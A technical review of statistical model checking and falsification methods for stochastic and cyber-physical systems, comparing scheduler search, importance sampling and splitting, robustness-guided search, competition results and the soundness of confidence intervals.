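A win over BoTorch is plausible on this kind of problem, but depends on the set-up. Fitting a Gaussian process, the standard statistical model in Bayesian optimisation, takes about a thousand times as much computing for ten times as many points. A user with a million runs therefore has to make many runs from each of a few hundred or a few thousand points, and the split between points and runs per point can decide the result. The usual Gaussian process also assumes that the function varies at a similar rate everywhere, which poorly describes a narrow peak on a flat plain, or a hitting probability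 that jumps when a car starts in a different lane. When one run takes an hour and the user can make only a few hundred, these problems mostly disappear, and a method that gets the most out of each result could well do better.

### Protocols with billions of choices

D'Argenio and colleagues tested smart sampling on standard models from the literature on exact model checking, mostly with 100,000 runs per round and with error and risk both set to 0.01. For most of the models, they could compare the estimates with exact values.

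One model describes a wireless network in which devices that share a channel wait a random time after a collision before they transmit again. Smart sampling estimated the highest and lowest probabilities of a second collision within a given number of steps, up to 100, depending on how the model's open choices are resolved. Each estimate took 1.2 million runs and was within 0.01 of the true value. In earlier work, simple sampling took about 270 million runs for the same kind of estimate, more than 200 times as many, because the tool measured each of 4,000 schedulers (rules for resolving the open choices) with 67,937 runs.

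The number of simulation runs also shows how easy the search was. The 1.2 million runs were split into 12 rounds. Under the published algorithm, a search with about ten halving rounds must have started them with hundreds of schedulers that had produced hits. On the sharpest test peak, about 11 of 5,000 candidates would get that far. Good schedulers for the wireless network were plentiful, so most of the saving came from ruling out mediocre ones with few runs.

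The errors on two other models support the same conclusion. For the computer virus that chooses which machine to infect next, the estimated maximum probabilities were between 0.0001 too low and 0.0083 too high. For a gossip protocol, in which machines spread information by passing it to their neighbours, they were never too low and at most 0.0095 too high. A search that had missed the best schedulers would give estimates that were too low. These were too high because smart sampling reports the highest of several estimates, which is usually slightly too high by chance. So the tool had found schedulers about as good as the best, and most of the error is measurement noise.

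The largest model, in which six tourists try to agree on a meeting place, has about 5 × 10¹⁶ states. Listing them all at one byte per state would take 50 million gigabytes. Smart sampling estimated the minimum probability that the tourists have met, over all ways of making the model's open choices, at 0.496 after 20 steps and 0.745 after 25. This took a few tens of seconds on 64 processor cores. The true values, which the researchers inferred from smaller versions of the model, are 0.5 and 0.75.

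This result is an impressive demonstration of scale, but it is weak evidence of how well the search works. No scheduler can have a probability below the true minimum, so an estimate of 0.496 again means the tool found a scheduler at or very near the minimum and slightly underestimated its probability. A model with a few hundred states can be harder for smart sampling if good schedulers are rarer in it.

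The time needed to test a probability against a threshold depends strongly on how close the threshold is to the true value. In a model of wired Ethernet, the maximum probability of the property being checked was 0.86. On a single machine, smart hypothesis testing took 3.5 seconds to confirm that some scheduler gives a probability above 0.8 and 2.9 seconds to reject a threshold of 0.9, but 737 seconds at a threshold of 0.85. Wald's test takes many more runs when the threshold is this close, and the tool also has to find a scheduler whose probability is within 0.01 of the maximum.

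### The protocol that smart sampling got wrong

The exception was a self-stabilising protocol by Amos Israeli and Marc Jalfon. A group of machines passes tokens around, and a machine may use a shared resource only while it holds a token. A fault can create extra tokens. At each step, a scheduler picks a token, which moves to a randomly chosen neighbouring machine, and two tokens that meet merge into one. The system has recovered when only one token is left.

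With 100,000 runs per round, the estimates for this protocol fell outside the stated error of 0.01. D'Argenio and colleagues present it as an example of a model in which very few schedulers come close to the optimum. A good scheduler has to pick the right token in many different arrangements, and a random one gets only some right. If the outcome depended on 20 arrangements with two options each, and only one combination was nearly optimal, about one scheduler in a million would be good. Smart sampling with 100,000 runs per round draws at most 100,000 candidates, so they would probably not include a good one.

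Good candidates can be just as rare among continuous starting states. The sharpest test peak in four dimensions is at least half its maximum height in only about one starting state in 5 million. But a starting state a little way up a smooth peak has better ones next to it, and HooVer can use it to find them. PlasmaLab can't improve a partly correct scheduler in this way. A scheduler that gets 15 of 20 picks right is closer to the best one than a scheduler that gets 10 right, but PlasmaLab identifies schedulers by integers, and the hash function gives the next integer 20 unrelated picks. The search therefore cannot keep the 15 good picks and change the other five.

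### Schedulers have no natural map

HooVer needs a search space that it can divide into regions whose members behave alike, such as the space of starting positions. An engineer could also make HooVer search over the integers that PlasmaLab uses to represent schedulers. However, every large block of integers contains about the same share of good schedulers, so the averages of two halves would differ only by chance, and HooVer would keep splitting whichever half happened to have the better average. This would amount to random sampling with a less efficient split of the budget.

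A better encoding groups schedulers by the choices they make. Musavi and colleagues note that a finite number of action choices can become part of the starting state. If a run has 20 two-way choices in a fixed order, a scheduler is a list of 20 zeros and ones. The first cut of the tree separates schedulers that begin with 0 from those that begin with 1, and each further cut settles one more choice. This helps if the early choices matter most, because a poor first choice then lowers the average of its whole half. If the last choice matters most, every region near the top of the tree contains equal numbers of good and bad schedulers, so the early cuts don't guide the search.

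The encoding also covers only schedulers whose choices don't depend on what happens during the run. In the virus model, for example, the next machine to attack should depend on which machines are already infected. A scheduler that takes the state into account needs an entry for every state that offers a choice, so a model with 1,000 such states requires a search in 1,000 dimensions. Tree search is impractical at that size because it would need 1,000 levels to settle each choice once.

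In their 2025 paper on sampling for several goals, D'Argenio and colleagues mention that a user who knows the model can make good strategies more common in the sample by biasing the random draw towards certain choices. They add that no fixed bias improves results on every model, so their own tool draws uniformly. In the token protocol, a user might bias the draw towards moving the tokens that are closest together.

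### Learning from the states that runs pass through

A search can learn from runs through a protocol because they often revisit the same states. If picking one token in a certain arrangement leads to more hits than picking another, the search can record this and use it in later runs, whatever the rest of the scheduler does. Reinforcement learning works this way, and it could find the 15 good picks in the example above and then improve the other five.

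PlasmaLab's developers, D'Argenio and colleagues, compared smart sampling with an algorithm of this kind that David Henriques and colleagues published in 2012. The algorithm starts with random choices, simulates runs, and makes the choices that appeared in successful runs more likely. After several rounds, it tests the resulting scheduler against a threshold and starts again if the test fails. D'Argenio and colleagues used the same Ethernet and wireless models and report that smart sampling seemed generally much faster, even though it ran on one machine and the earlier tests had run in parallel. They call the comparison informal because the 2012 paper does not give enough detail about error limits or the number of processors.

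They also criticise the method itself. A choice may appear often in successful runs simply because it comes up often in all runs, so it isn't necessarily the best one. The algorithm can therefore settle on a mediocre scheduler, and it sometimes succeeds only because each restart begins from a different point. More runs per round can make it worse by making the restarts more alike. Because the algorithm keeps testing new schedulers until one passes, it will eventually accept a false result by chance.

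Later work avoids the last problem by separating learning from measurement. *Learning optimal decisions for stochastic hybrid systems* uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running score for each action in each state. Its systems have continuous variables such as temperature, so exact states would never repeat. The learner therefore treats nearby states as the same, while the simulator keeps the precise values. After learning, statistical model checking uses new runs to estimate the learned scheduler's hitting probability. Grouping nearby states also makes the distance between states matter again, but for every state along a run and not just the starting one.

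Learning a scheduler takes more memory, because a learner needs an entry for each state and action it encounters, whereas PlasmaLab stores a scheduler as a single integer whatever the size of the model. In 2025, D'Argenio and colleagues gave this as a reason to keep sampling integers. A table of all 5 × 10¹⁶ states of the tourist model would be too large to store, although a learner would store only the states its runs reached, or could use a coarser version of the state. A complete table would fit easily in memory for the small versions of the token protocol, where smart sampling did badly.

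### Comparisons by outsiders

There is little neutral evidence on how these approaches rank. None of the comparisons above ran HooVer on a protocol, and HooVer's own team set up PlasmaLab for every driving test. The closest thing to a neutral comparison is a yearly friendly competition for verification tools, part of a workshop on applied verification. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Abate, Blom and colleagues, 2022) lists the tools that had taken part in the competition's category for stochastic models up to that year, and neither HooVer nor PlasmaLab is among them.

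Two participants use rival methods to search over schedulers. MODES draws schedulers at random, as PlasmaLab does. HYPEG, a library for systems that mix continuous flows with random events, uses reinforcement learning. In earlier years both had estimated how likely a tank of heated liquid, whose pumps and valve can fail, is to run dry, overflow or overheat.

Abate and colleagues write that tools for stochastic models are not yet mature enough for a full competition on a standard set of problems. In 2022 they had introduced a deliberately minimal benchmark so that tools previously used on separate problems could all run the same one. A driving model with a few uncertain positions would also work as a shared benchmark, because HooVer, PlasmaLab and a reinforcement learner could all handle it.

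The competition also includes Prohver, from the same toolset as MODES. It analyses the model's equations instead of simulating it and calculates an upper limit on the maximum hitting probability. Random sampling of schedulers gives a lower limit, subject to statistical error. When both Prohver and MODES can handle a model, an engineer can compare the two limits to see how much a search might have missed. HooVer and PlasmaLab cannot show this from hits and misses alone.

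## When failure is rare even from the worst state

In the tests so far, runs from the most dangerous starting state failed often: 30% of the time from the top of the synthetic peak, and 59% to 98% of the time from the worst cases in the driving models. Engineers who build critical components aim for far lower failure rates. Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke (2026), in *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization*, give the example of memory chips. A chip holds millions of cells, so each cell may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. With a million cells at 10⁻⁷ each, about one chip in ten would contain a faulty cell.

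At these probabilities, both kinds of search stop working because almost every run ends without a failure, even from the worst state.

### A hundred hits take a billion runs

The relative error of an estimated probability depends on the number of hits. With 100 hits, the standard error is about 10% of the estimate, and at a probability of 10⁻⁷ it takes about a billion runs to collect 100 hits. Buckingham and colleagues get the same figure from the standard error formula, √(P(1 − P)/N). If one run takes a second, a billion runs take 32 years on one processor.

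Okamoto's formula requires even more runs because it has to hold whatever the true probability is. In the earlier one-in-a-million example, it requires 7 trillion runs, whereas about 15 million should be enough based on the standard error. Even 15 million runs are too many for a detailed vehicle simulator.

Comparing starting states takes almost as many runs as measuring the failure probability of one. If one state fails with probability 10⁻⁷ and another with 2 × 10⁻⁷, a tool needs about 120 million runs from each before the difference reaches two standard errors. PlasmaLab's smart sampling would almost certainly stall in its scouting round. Its threshold test would give each candidate 10 million runs at a threshold of 10⁻⁷, so testing 1,000 candidates would take 10 billion runs. HooVer makes runs in batches of 100, and only one batch in 100,000 from the worst state would contain a failure.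 Until a failure occurred, HooVer would split regions in order of size, as it does on the flat part of a function with a sharp peak.

A tool can handle this in two ways. It can change the probabilities of the chance events inside the runs so that failures become common, and then correct for the change. Or it can have the simulator report how close each run came to failure, so that near misses also provide information. Statisticians developed most of the methods that estimate a probability, and people who test control systems developed most of the methods that look for the worst run, but the two groups now borrow a lot from each other.

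### Importance sampling: simulate a worse driver

*Importance sampling* replaces the real probabilities of the chance events with others that make failure more frequent. Let u be the list of chance events in one run, p(u) its probability in the real system and q(u) its probability in the altered simulation. The estimate from N altered runs is

P ≈ (1/N) × Σ [p(uᵢ)/q(uᵢ)] × (1 if run i fails, otherwise 0).

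Each failure counts in proportion to its real probability divided by its probability in the altered simulation. If the altered simulation produces a certain crash a thousand times too often, that crash counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The two cars from the first example show how many runs this can save. Suppose the follower is 3 units behind the leader with ten steps left, and better sensors have cut the chance that it wrongly cruises from 0.15 per step to 0.00005. Each lapse closes the gap by 1 unit, and a gap of 1 unit counts as a collision, so a crash takes at least two lapses. There are 45 ways to choose two steps out of ten, so the probability of a crash is about 45 × 0.00005², or 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Plain simulation would need about 890 million runs to estimate this with a 10% standard error.

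Now simulate a much worse driver who lapses with probability 0.2. About 62% of the runs crash. A run with k lapses gets the weight

(0.00005/0.2)^k × (0.99995/0.8)^(10−k),

which is 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ for two lapses and practically zero for more. About 30% of the runs have exactly two lapses, and 0.30 × 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ gives back the true probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. The standard error falls to 10% after only about 230 runs.

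A bad choice of altered probabilities can make the estimate far too low without any obvious sign of error. If the simulated driver lapses with probability 0.9, practically every run crashes, but about three quarters of the runs contain nine or ten lapses. Such crashes essentially never happen in reality, so their weights are almost zero. A thousand runs at this setting would typically give an estimate below 10⁻¹⁸, at least ten orders of magnitude too low. The results would also agree closely with each other, so the calculated standard error would be tiny.

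The most likely crash shows which chance events to make more frequent, and by roughly how much. Corso and colleagues treat finding the most likely failure as a separate task from falsification and the estimation of failure probabilities. In one version, the search first minimises a measure of safety and then, once it has found a failure, maximises the probability of the disturbances that caused it. For the two cars, the search would end at a run with exactly two lapses in ten steps, which suggests raising the lapse rate to about 0.2. Any particular run of that kind has a probability of only 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, but there are 45 such runs, so their total probability is 45 times higher. The probability of the most likely failure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk.

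Importance sampling also needs more access to the simulator than HooVer's interface offers. The tool must change the probabilities inside the simulator and calculate both p(u) and q(u) for each run. It can do neither with a black box that draws its own random numbers.

Where that access exists, a search over starting states becomes practical again. At 230 runs each, 5,000 random candidates would take about 1.2 million runs, fewer than some of PlasmaLab's searches used in earlier tests. HooVer could also use the weighted results, but its noise and smoothness settings, which are meant for results between 0 and 1, would have to be reduced to match values of a few ten-millionths. The saving depends on one altered lapse rate suiting all the candidates, and a rate chosen for a car 3 units behind may be quite wrong for one 20 units behind.

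### Importance splitting: save the runs that come close

*Importance splitting* keeps the system's real probabilities unchanged. It divides the path to failure into levels, such as gaps of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 unit, and estimates the chance of reaching each level from the one before. The probability of failure is the product of these chances.

Suppose there are five levels, and a run that has reached one level reaches the next with probability 0.1. The failure probability is then 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A splitting algorithm would proceed like this:

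1. Start 4,500 runs from the chosen starting state. About 450 of them reach the first level. Save the state of the system at the moment each one gets there.
2. Start 4,500 new runs from the saved states, using each state about ten times with fresh random numbers. About 450 reach the second level. Save those states.
3. Repeat for the remaining levels. In the last stage, about 450 runs reach the unsafe set.
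4. Multiply the five proportions.

This takes 22,500 runs, most of them short because they begin partway. Each proportion has a relative standard error of about 4.5%, so the combined error across the five independent stages is √5 × 4.5%, or about 10%. Plain simulation would need about 10 million runs for the same precision, and 22,500 plain runs would most likely produce no failures. For a probability of 10⁻⁷, splitting with seven such levels needs about 44,000 runs, compared with a billion for plain simulation.

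The error is larger than in this ideal case if the levels are uneven. If runs reach one level from the level before with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.0001, the same precision takes about a million runs per stage. The error also grows if runs reach a level in very different conditions. One car may reach a gap of 4 units while braking hard and another while speeding up. If only the second kind ever crashes, the estimate depends on how many of those the tool happened to save. Levels based on distance don't help with crashes that skip them, such as when a failed sensor makes the car accelerate while it is still 30 units away.

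Splitting needs a simulator that can save its state and continue from there. The simulation must also be random after the restart, because otherwise every copy would be identical. *Subset simulation*, which Buckingham and colleagues mention as an alternative to importance sampling, covers the case where all the random values are drawn before the run begins. It makes small random changes to the values that led to a near failure and keeps each change if the new run still reaches the level.

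PlasmaLab supports both importance sampling and splitting. Its developers Cyrille Jegourel, Axel Legay and Sean Sedwards published a method in 2012 that tunes importance sampling automatically. It uses one parameter for each command of the model, rather than one for every transition, and repeatedly adjusts these parameters to favour the runs that reached the rare event. In 2013 they adapted splitting to statistical model checking. They derive the levels from the logical property under test and describe two algorithms, one with levels fixed by the user and one that finds suitable levels as it runs.

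Neither technique chooses a starting state. Applying splitting to 5,000 candidates at 44,000 runs each would take about 220 million runs. A sensible shortcut is to rank candidates by how often their runs reach the early levels and drop the lower half, as smart sampling does with hits. This assumes that the states whose runs often get close to failure are also the ones whose runs fail, which can be false.

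### The robustness score: how close did the run come?

The robustness score measures how close a run came to violating a requirement. If the requirement is that two cars always stay more than 7.5 units apart, a run's score is its smallest gap minus 7.5. A run whose gap goes from 14 to 11.2 to 8.3 and back up to 9.0 scores +0.8. A run whose gap goes from 14 to 10.5 to 7.1 and back up to 8.8 scores −0.4 and violates the requirement, even though the gap recovers. A hit-or-miss simulator, which records only whether a run violates the requirement, would treat the +0.8 run the same as one in which the cars never came within 50 units of each other.

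Similar rules cover more complicated requirements. The score for an "always" requirement is the smallest value over time, and the score for an "eventually" requirement is the largest. If several conditions must all hold, the score is the smallest of their scores, so with five cars in a row only the closest pair affects it.

Falsification is then a minimisation problem, in which we simulate an input, score the result and choose another input, stopping as soon as a score is negative. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses the example of a simulated car with an automatic gearbox that must not exceed a speed of 120 during its first 20 seconds. The input consists of seven throttle values and three brake values. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds and a score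 of about +0.4, although the car exceeds 120 shortly afterwards. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and a score of about −0.2. The near miss gives a good indication of which input to try next.

Corso and colleagues point out that the score can change abruptly and that the variable with the largest numbers can dominate it. Engine speed runs in the thousands and road speed in the tens, so a combined score may not reflect road speed at all. Requirements of the form "if A happens, then B must follow" cause another problem, because a run in which A never happens satisfies them trivially. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* with the rules for ships on a collision course, which require one vessel to give way. Their search first minimises the distance to an encounter in which the rule applies,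 and then the margin by which the vessel obeys it.

Some requirements give the search no gradient to follow. In the gearbox model, for example, the car must stay in a newly selected gear for at least 2.5 seconds. Many different inputs get exactly the same score on this requirement, so the score guides the search no better than a pass-or-fail result would.

### The lowest average margin can be the wrong target

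In a stochastic system, the same starting state can give a different score in each run. In 2014, Abbas, Hoxha, Fainekos and Ueda proposed minimising the expected robustness, meaning the average score over many runs. Their method searches for the operating conditions with the lowest average, then uses statistical model checking to estimate how often the system fails under those conditions.

The average is much easier to estimate than a tiny probability, since every run contributes to it. But a low average and frequent failure are different things. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, and compare two starting states:

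| | Average score | Standard deviation | Probability of a negative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 1 | 0.1 | about 10⁻²³ |
| State B | 2 | 2 | 16% |

A search for the lowest average returns state A, from which the system practically never fails. More runs reinforce this mistake. After 100 runs from each state, the averages are known to within about 0.01 for A and 0.2 for B, which leaves no doubt that A has the lower one. Model checking then confirms that A is safe, and state B, where one run in six fails, is never checked.

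Counting failures would have exposed the error here, because about 16 of the 100 runs from B fail. Counting would not help with a state C whose score has an average of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 1. C fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁷, which is far higher than A's, yet a thousand runs from each would almost certainly show no failures. Replacing the average with a bad-case value, such as the score that only 1% of runs fall below, would fix the comparison between A and B. It would still wrongly rank A as more likely to fail than C, because that value is 0.77 for A and 2.9 for C.

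The average score divided by the standard deviation ranks all three states correctly: 10 for A, 5.2 for C and 1 for B, with smaller values meaning more danger. If the scores follow a bell curve, this ratio determines the failure probability exactly, and a thousand runs from state C estimate the ratio well enough to place the probability within a factor of about two. That is far fewer than a billion runs, but the estimate depends entirely on the shape of the curve far beyond any score the runs have produced. Suppose that once in 100,000 runs from state C, a sensor drops out and the car crashes. The true failure probability is then a hundred times higher than the bell curve predicts, and a thousand runs have a 99% chance of containing no dropout.

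The graded score can guide a search, but estimating the failure probability requires runs that fail or an assumption about such runs. Splitting and importance sampling produce failing runs, but a search on expected robustness doesn't. A cautious user would pass along several candidates whose robustness varies widely, as well as the one with the lowest average.

### What the falsification competition measures

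The yearly workshop on applied verification has categories for stochastic models and for falsification, and the falsification category offers the best public comparison of search methods. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's edition. Eight tools took part, each with ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The organisers independently checked many of the reported violations. They also ran uniform random search, which draws each input without using earlier results.

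Random search was tested on 16 of the benchmark requirements, ten for the gearbox model and six for a line of five cars. When the inputs had the competition's fixed format, it found a violation in all ten trials on 13 of them. The table shows four of the requirements, and each cell gives the number of successful trials and the average number of simulations in those trials.

| Requirement | Random search | Bayesian optimisation (ConBO-LS) | Language model (GLLMPro) |
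|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 5 trials, 1,132 runs | 10 trials, 1 run |
| With low engine speed, road speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds | 10 trials, 472 runs | 6 trials, 782 runs | 9 trials, 317 runs |
| The last two cars stay within 40 units | 10 trials, 16 runs | 10 trials, 18 runs | 10 trials, 2 runs |
| A nested rule about the gaps between cars | 10 trials, 37 runs | 10 trials, 32 runs | 7 trials, 251 runs |

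ConBO-LS was handicapped by spreading a single budget of 1,500 runs over all the requirements of a model. Even so, random search beat or matched it on two of the four rows, and on several others the choice of search method hardly mattered, because violations of these requirements are common. If random search finds a violation after 16 runs on average, about one random input in 16 violates the requirement.

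In ten trials of 1,500 runs, random search never found an input that broke the speed limit of 120. Such inputs lie in one corner of the search space, where the throttle stays fully open and the brake stays off, and a random draw of many separate values almost never lands there. Random search also failed in every trial for one requirement on the line of cars, two on an engine's fuel control and one on a steam condenser.

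Which case applies can depend on how the tester describes the inputs. In the gearbox model with piecewise constant inputs, random search found a violation of one gear-change rule in all ten trials, after about 20 runs on average. When participants chose their own form of input for the same model and rule, it found a violation in only one trial, after 923 runs.

Khandait and colleagues declare no winner and stress that some tools needed tuning for each problem. One team studied the model beforehand and wrote a guide for each requirement. Its guide for the speed limit favoured high throttle and no braking, but the tool never found a violation, presumably because it got near the corner without reaching it.

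GLLMPro, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to generate inputs, broke the speed limit with its first simulation in all ten trials. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report the same pattern for their tool, LLM-Falsifier, which gives a language model the signal names, the outputs of earlier runs and the moment at which each run came closest to a violation. LLM-Falsifier needed the fewest simulations on 14 of 21 competition requirements and typically succeeded with the first one on six of them. The researchers note that a purely numerical optimiser could hardly do this, because it has no information about the system before its first sample.

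This reflects knowledge about cars more than skill at searching, since anyone who reads "throttle" and "speed" will suggest full throttle. On the nested rule about gaps, where the names provide few clues, GLLMPro needed more runs than random search and failed in three trials. A language model should therefore be most useful for finding failures that an experienced engineer would also think of, and it would save that engineer time. There is less evidence that it can find failures nobody expects.

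Other tools get more out of each run by learning how the system behaves. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, fit a neural network to the recorded runs, turn it into explicit equations, and use these to calculate the input that would do most to break the requirement. They then try this input on the real simulator. If it doesn't cause a violation, they add the new run to the training data and repeat the process. On benchmarks from the 2024 competition, the method needed orders of magnitude fewer simulations than optimisers that do not model the system's behaviour. Each run of a deterministic simulator provides thousands of data points about the system's equations, whereas those optimisers use only a single score from it.

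### A competition about the other kind of rarity

We can conclude little from these results about systems that fail once in ten million runs from a given state. The competition's models are effectively deterministic, so an input either breaks the rule every time or never does, and the only difficulty is finding one that does. A tool may stop at the first violation without estimating how likely it is.

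Part-X, which belongs to the same toolbox as ConBO-LS, does try to measure the share of inputs that violate the rule. It divides the input space into regions, fits a statistical model to the scores in each, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for that share. This is the same quantity as the near-optimal share, and a user would most want to know it when a search finds nothing.

The reported intervals may be unreliable. For another rule on gear changes, with inputs in the fixed format, Part-X gave an interval from 0 to 0. But Part-X found violations in all ten trials. Random search did too, after 74 runs on average, so roughly 1.3% of inputs must break the rule. The interval was also 0 to 0 for the requirement that all five cars stay more than 7.5 units apart, although random search found a violation in six of its ten trials. Khandait and colleagues report the intervals but say that they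 do not analyse them in depth.

The category for stochastic models might eventually test both skills at once. According to *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the category's 2025 edition mainly introduced new benchmarks, including a water distribution network and a set of simplified problems that should allow competition between tools that could not be compared directly before.

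The number of violations a search finds is not a failure rate. For example, Müller and colleagues use falsification while training a ship controller. At every iteration, they search for encounters in which the current controller breaks the traffic rules, and the controller then practises on them. They report that this makes rule compliance more consistent. But an optimiser chose those encounters because they were bad, so the share that ends in a violation doesn't measure how often the controller would break the rules at sea. Estimating that rate would require simulating encounters at their natural frequencies, using importance sampling or splitting if violations had become rare.

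### Bayesian optimisation at one in ten million

Buckingham and colleagues combine a search with a probability estimate. They study manufactured products, where a design x comes out of the factory as x + u. The random error u has a known distribution, and the product fails if some measured quantity f(x + u) exceeds a limit. They look for the design with the lowest probability of failure when that probability is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ and every measurement of f is expensive.

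Their method estimates failure probabilities without waiting for a rare failure to happen. Since f returns a number and not only pass or fail, they can fit a Gaussian process to a modest number of measurements. The fitted model is quick to evaluate, so they can run it on a great many simulated manufacturing errors and calculate each design's failure probability from the results. They use importance sampling for this step, with errors three times as large as the real ones. They measure f only to improve the model, choosing points near the boundary between working and failing products and close enough to a good design for a manufacturing error to reach them.

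They tested this on 12 artificial problems with 2 to 16 dimensions and repeated each search 30 times. The best version, which looks one measurement ahead, came first or tied for first on 10 of them. Two older methods spread their measurements evenly along the whole boundary, which hurt their results most on the two-dimensional problems. On a problem with a circular boundary, where every part of the boundary matters equally, one of the older methods did just as well.

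This is strong evidence, with some qualifications, that a graded signal makes probabilities of 10⁻⁷ workable. The method looks for the design with the lowest failure probability, whereas a safety search looks for the starting state with the highest. The tools carry over in principle, and the reversed problem may even be easier in one respect, because the search moves towards where failures are most common. The method also assumes that the engineer knows the distribution of the random errors and can choose which ones to test. In a simulated drive, chance events occur over many time steps, and the simulator may not reveal them.

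The formula also implies that the importance sampling step becomes inefficient when errors are exaggerated in many dimensions. Suppose failure depends on a single direction and lies 5.2 standard deviations away, giving it a probability of 10⁻⁷. In one dimension, making the errors three times as large gives an estimate with a 10% standard error after about 10,000 samples. Each additional dimension irrelevant to the failure multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.2, because exaggerating errors there only makes the weights more uneven. With 16 dimensions, about 1.2 billion samples are needed, which is no better than plain simulation. Buckingham and colleagues evaluated their final designs with about a million samples of this kind. They spaced the samples evenly instead of drawing them independently, which helps, but their figures for the largest problems are probably much noisier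 than those for the small ones. The two-car example avoids this problem because it exaggerates only the lapses.

### Tilting a learned model: DiffTilt

DiffTilt also uses importance sampling, but to find failures rather than to estimate how likely they are. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) starts from two kinds of rarity. Only a fraction δ of the inputs is dangerous, and a run from a dangerous input fails only with probability ε. These effects multiply, and choosing the inputs better removes the factor δ but leaves ε unchanged.

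One approach is to learn a single model of inputs and runs together, then sample from a version of it that favours failures. The model is a diffusion model, the kind used to generate images by gradually removing noise, trained on inputs paired with the runs they produced. A method called *exponential tilting* multiplies the probability of each pair by e^(βS), where the score S is higher for more failure-like runs and β sets the strength of the tilt. Among all distributions that raise the average score by the same amount, the tilted one is closest to the original.

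How strong must the tilt be? If every failing pair scores at least m points more than every safe one, and failures have a probability p under the learned model, then their probability after tilting is at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × e^(−βm)).

For p = 10⁻⁷ this reaches one half when βm is about 16. A real score can't be expected to separate failing pairs from safe ones perfectly, but Khandait and colleagues prove a weaker result that requires only that failing pairs tend to score higher. Under that condition, the tilt raises the failure probability, though not necessarily close to 1. The result doesn't cover a score that gives the wrong ranking, as the average margin did for states A and C.

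DiffTilt generates a batch of candidates from the tilted model, runs one of them on the real simulator, and updates the score with the result. It was compared with FReaK, a falsifier that approximates the system with linear equations, on the gearbox, the line of cars and a new problem in which a truck must park its trailer. On the gearbox FReaK was clearly better. It broke all ten requirements in every trial, with fewer than ten runs on average, while DiffTilt never broke three of them, which were the speed limit and two of the flat rules about gears.

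The result was the opposite for the requirement that all five cars keep more than 7.5 units apart. DiffTilt succeeded in every trial after 10 to 18 runs on average, compared with 110.5 for FReaK, but these figures exclude the 4,000 runs used to train its diffusion model. FReaK needed about 350 runs for all six requirements on the line of cars combined, so DiffTilt used far more simulations in total. If the training inputs resembled the competition's random ones, around three or four of those 4,000 runs would probably have violated the requirement. Training the model makes more sense for a team that tests the same system against dozens of requirements or keeps changing them.

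DiffTilt's clearest success was on the truck problem, where a "violation" means that the truck reaches its parking place. DiffTilt succeeded in every trial of all six versions, while FReaK succeeded in only one trial of ten on two of them. DiffTilt could use a running measure of the truck's progress towards the parking place, which FReaK's logical format could not express. This more informative signal seems to have contributed to DiffTilt's advantage at least as much as the tilting did.

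All the systems in these tests are deterministic, so each input has only one possible run and ε is either 0 or 1. Khandait and colleagues show that their method then reduces to importance sampling over inputs alone, and they leave extending the analysis to stochastic systems for future work. The product of δ and ε motivates the method, but the case where both are small therefore remains untested. An example is a rare starting state from which a car still crashes only once in ten million drives.

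## Audits of the tools: what a reported probability guarantees

When a search ends, the tool reports a starting state and an estimate of its hitting probability, often with a stated error and confidence level. Someone deciding whether to approve a braking controller based on that report needs to know whether the stated confidence is justified and what it refers to. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) examines the first question for 11 statistical model checkers. Seven use a default method that can overstate its confidence.

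### When a confidence interval is sound

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true probability in at least 95% of analyses. A method's *coverage* is how often its intervals contain the true probability. Budde and colleagues call a method *sound* if its coverage reaches the stated confidence whatever the true probability is. This matters because a given system has one failure probability, and a method with good average coverage may still do badly at that value.

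For probabilities, we can calculate the coverage without running experiments. An analysis with 50 runs has only 51 possible results, from 0 hits to 50. For a given true probability, we can calculate how likely each result is and check whether its interval contains the true value. The coverage is the total probability of the results whose intervals contain it.

Take the textbook normal interval, which at 90% confidence is

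p̂ ± 1.645 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/50),

where p̂ is the proportion of hits, and suppose the true probability is 0.02. With one to four hits, the interval contains 0.02. With no hits, which happens 36% of the time, both p̂ and the width are zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. The coverage is therefore about 63% instead of 90%. This is an awkward place for a method to fail, because a run of misses is what safety testers hope to see.

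The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) avoids the problem by including every probability under which the observed count is not too unlikely. At 90% confidence, its upper end is the probability at which the observed number of hits or fewer would occur 5% of the time, and its lower end is the probability at which that number or more would occur 5% of the time. With no hits in 50 runs, the interval goes from 0 to 0.058. The method is sound, meaning that its 90% intervals contain the true probability at least 90% of the time, whatever that probability is.

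Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true probability. In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) therefore also ask that a method's intervals become as narrow as the user likes, given enough runs.

### The defaults of eleven tools

The audit covers two ways of using a tool. The user can fix the number of runs and have the tool compute the error, or fix the error and have the tool determine when to stop. The table lists the default methods for probabilities.

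| Tool | User fixes the number of runs | User fixes the error |
|---|---|---|
| PlasmaLab | Okamoto (sound) | Okamoto (sound) |
| SBIP | normal (unsound) | Okamoto (sound) |
| C-SMC | Okamoto (sound) | none |
| COSMOS | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | normal, rechecked after each run (unsound) |
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | Clopper-Pearson, rechecked after each run (unsound) |
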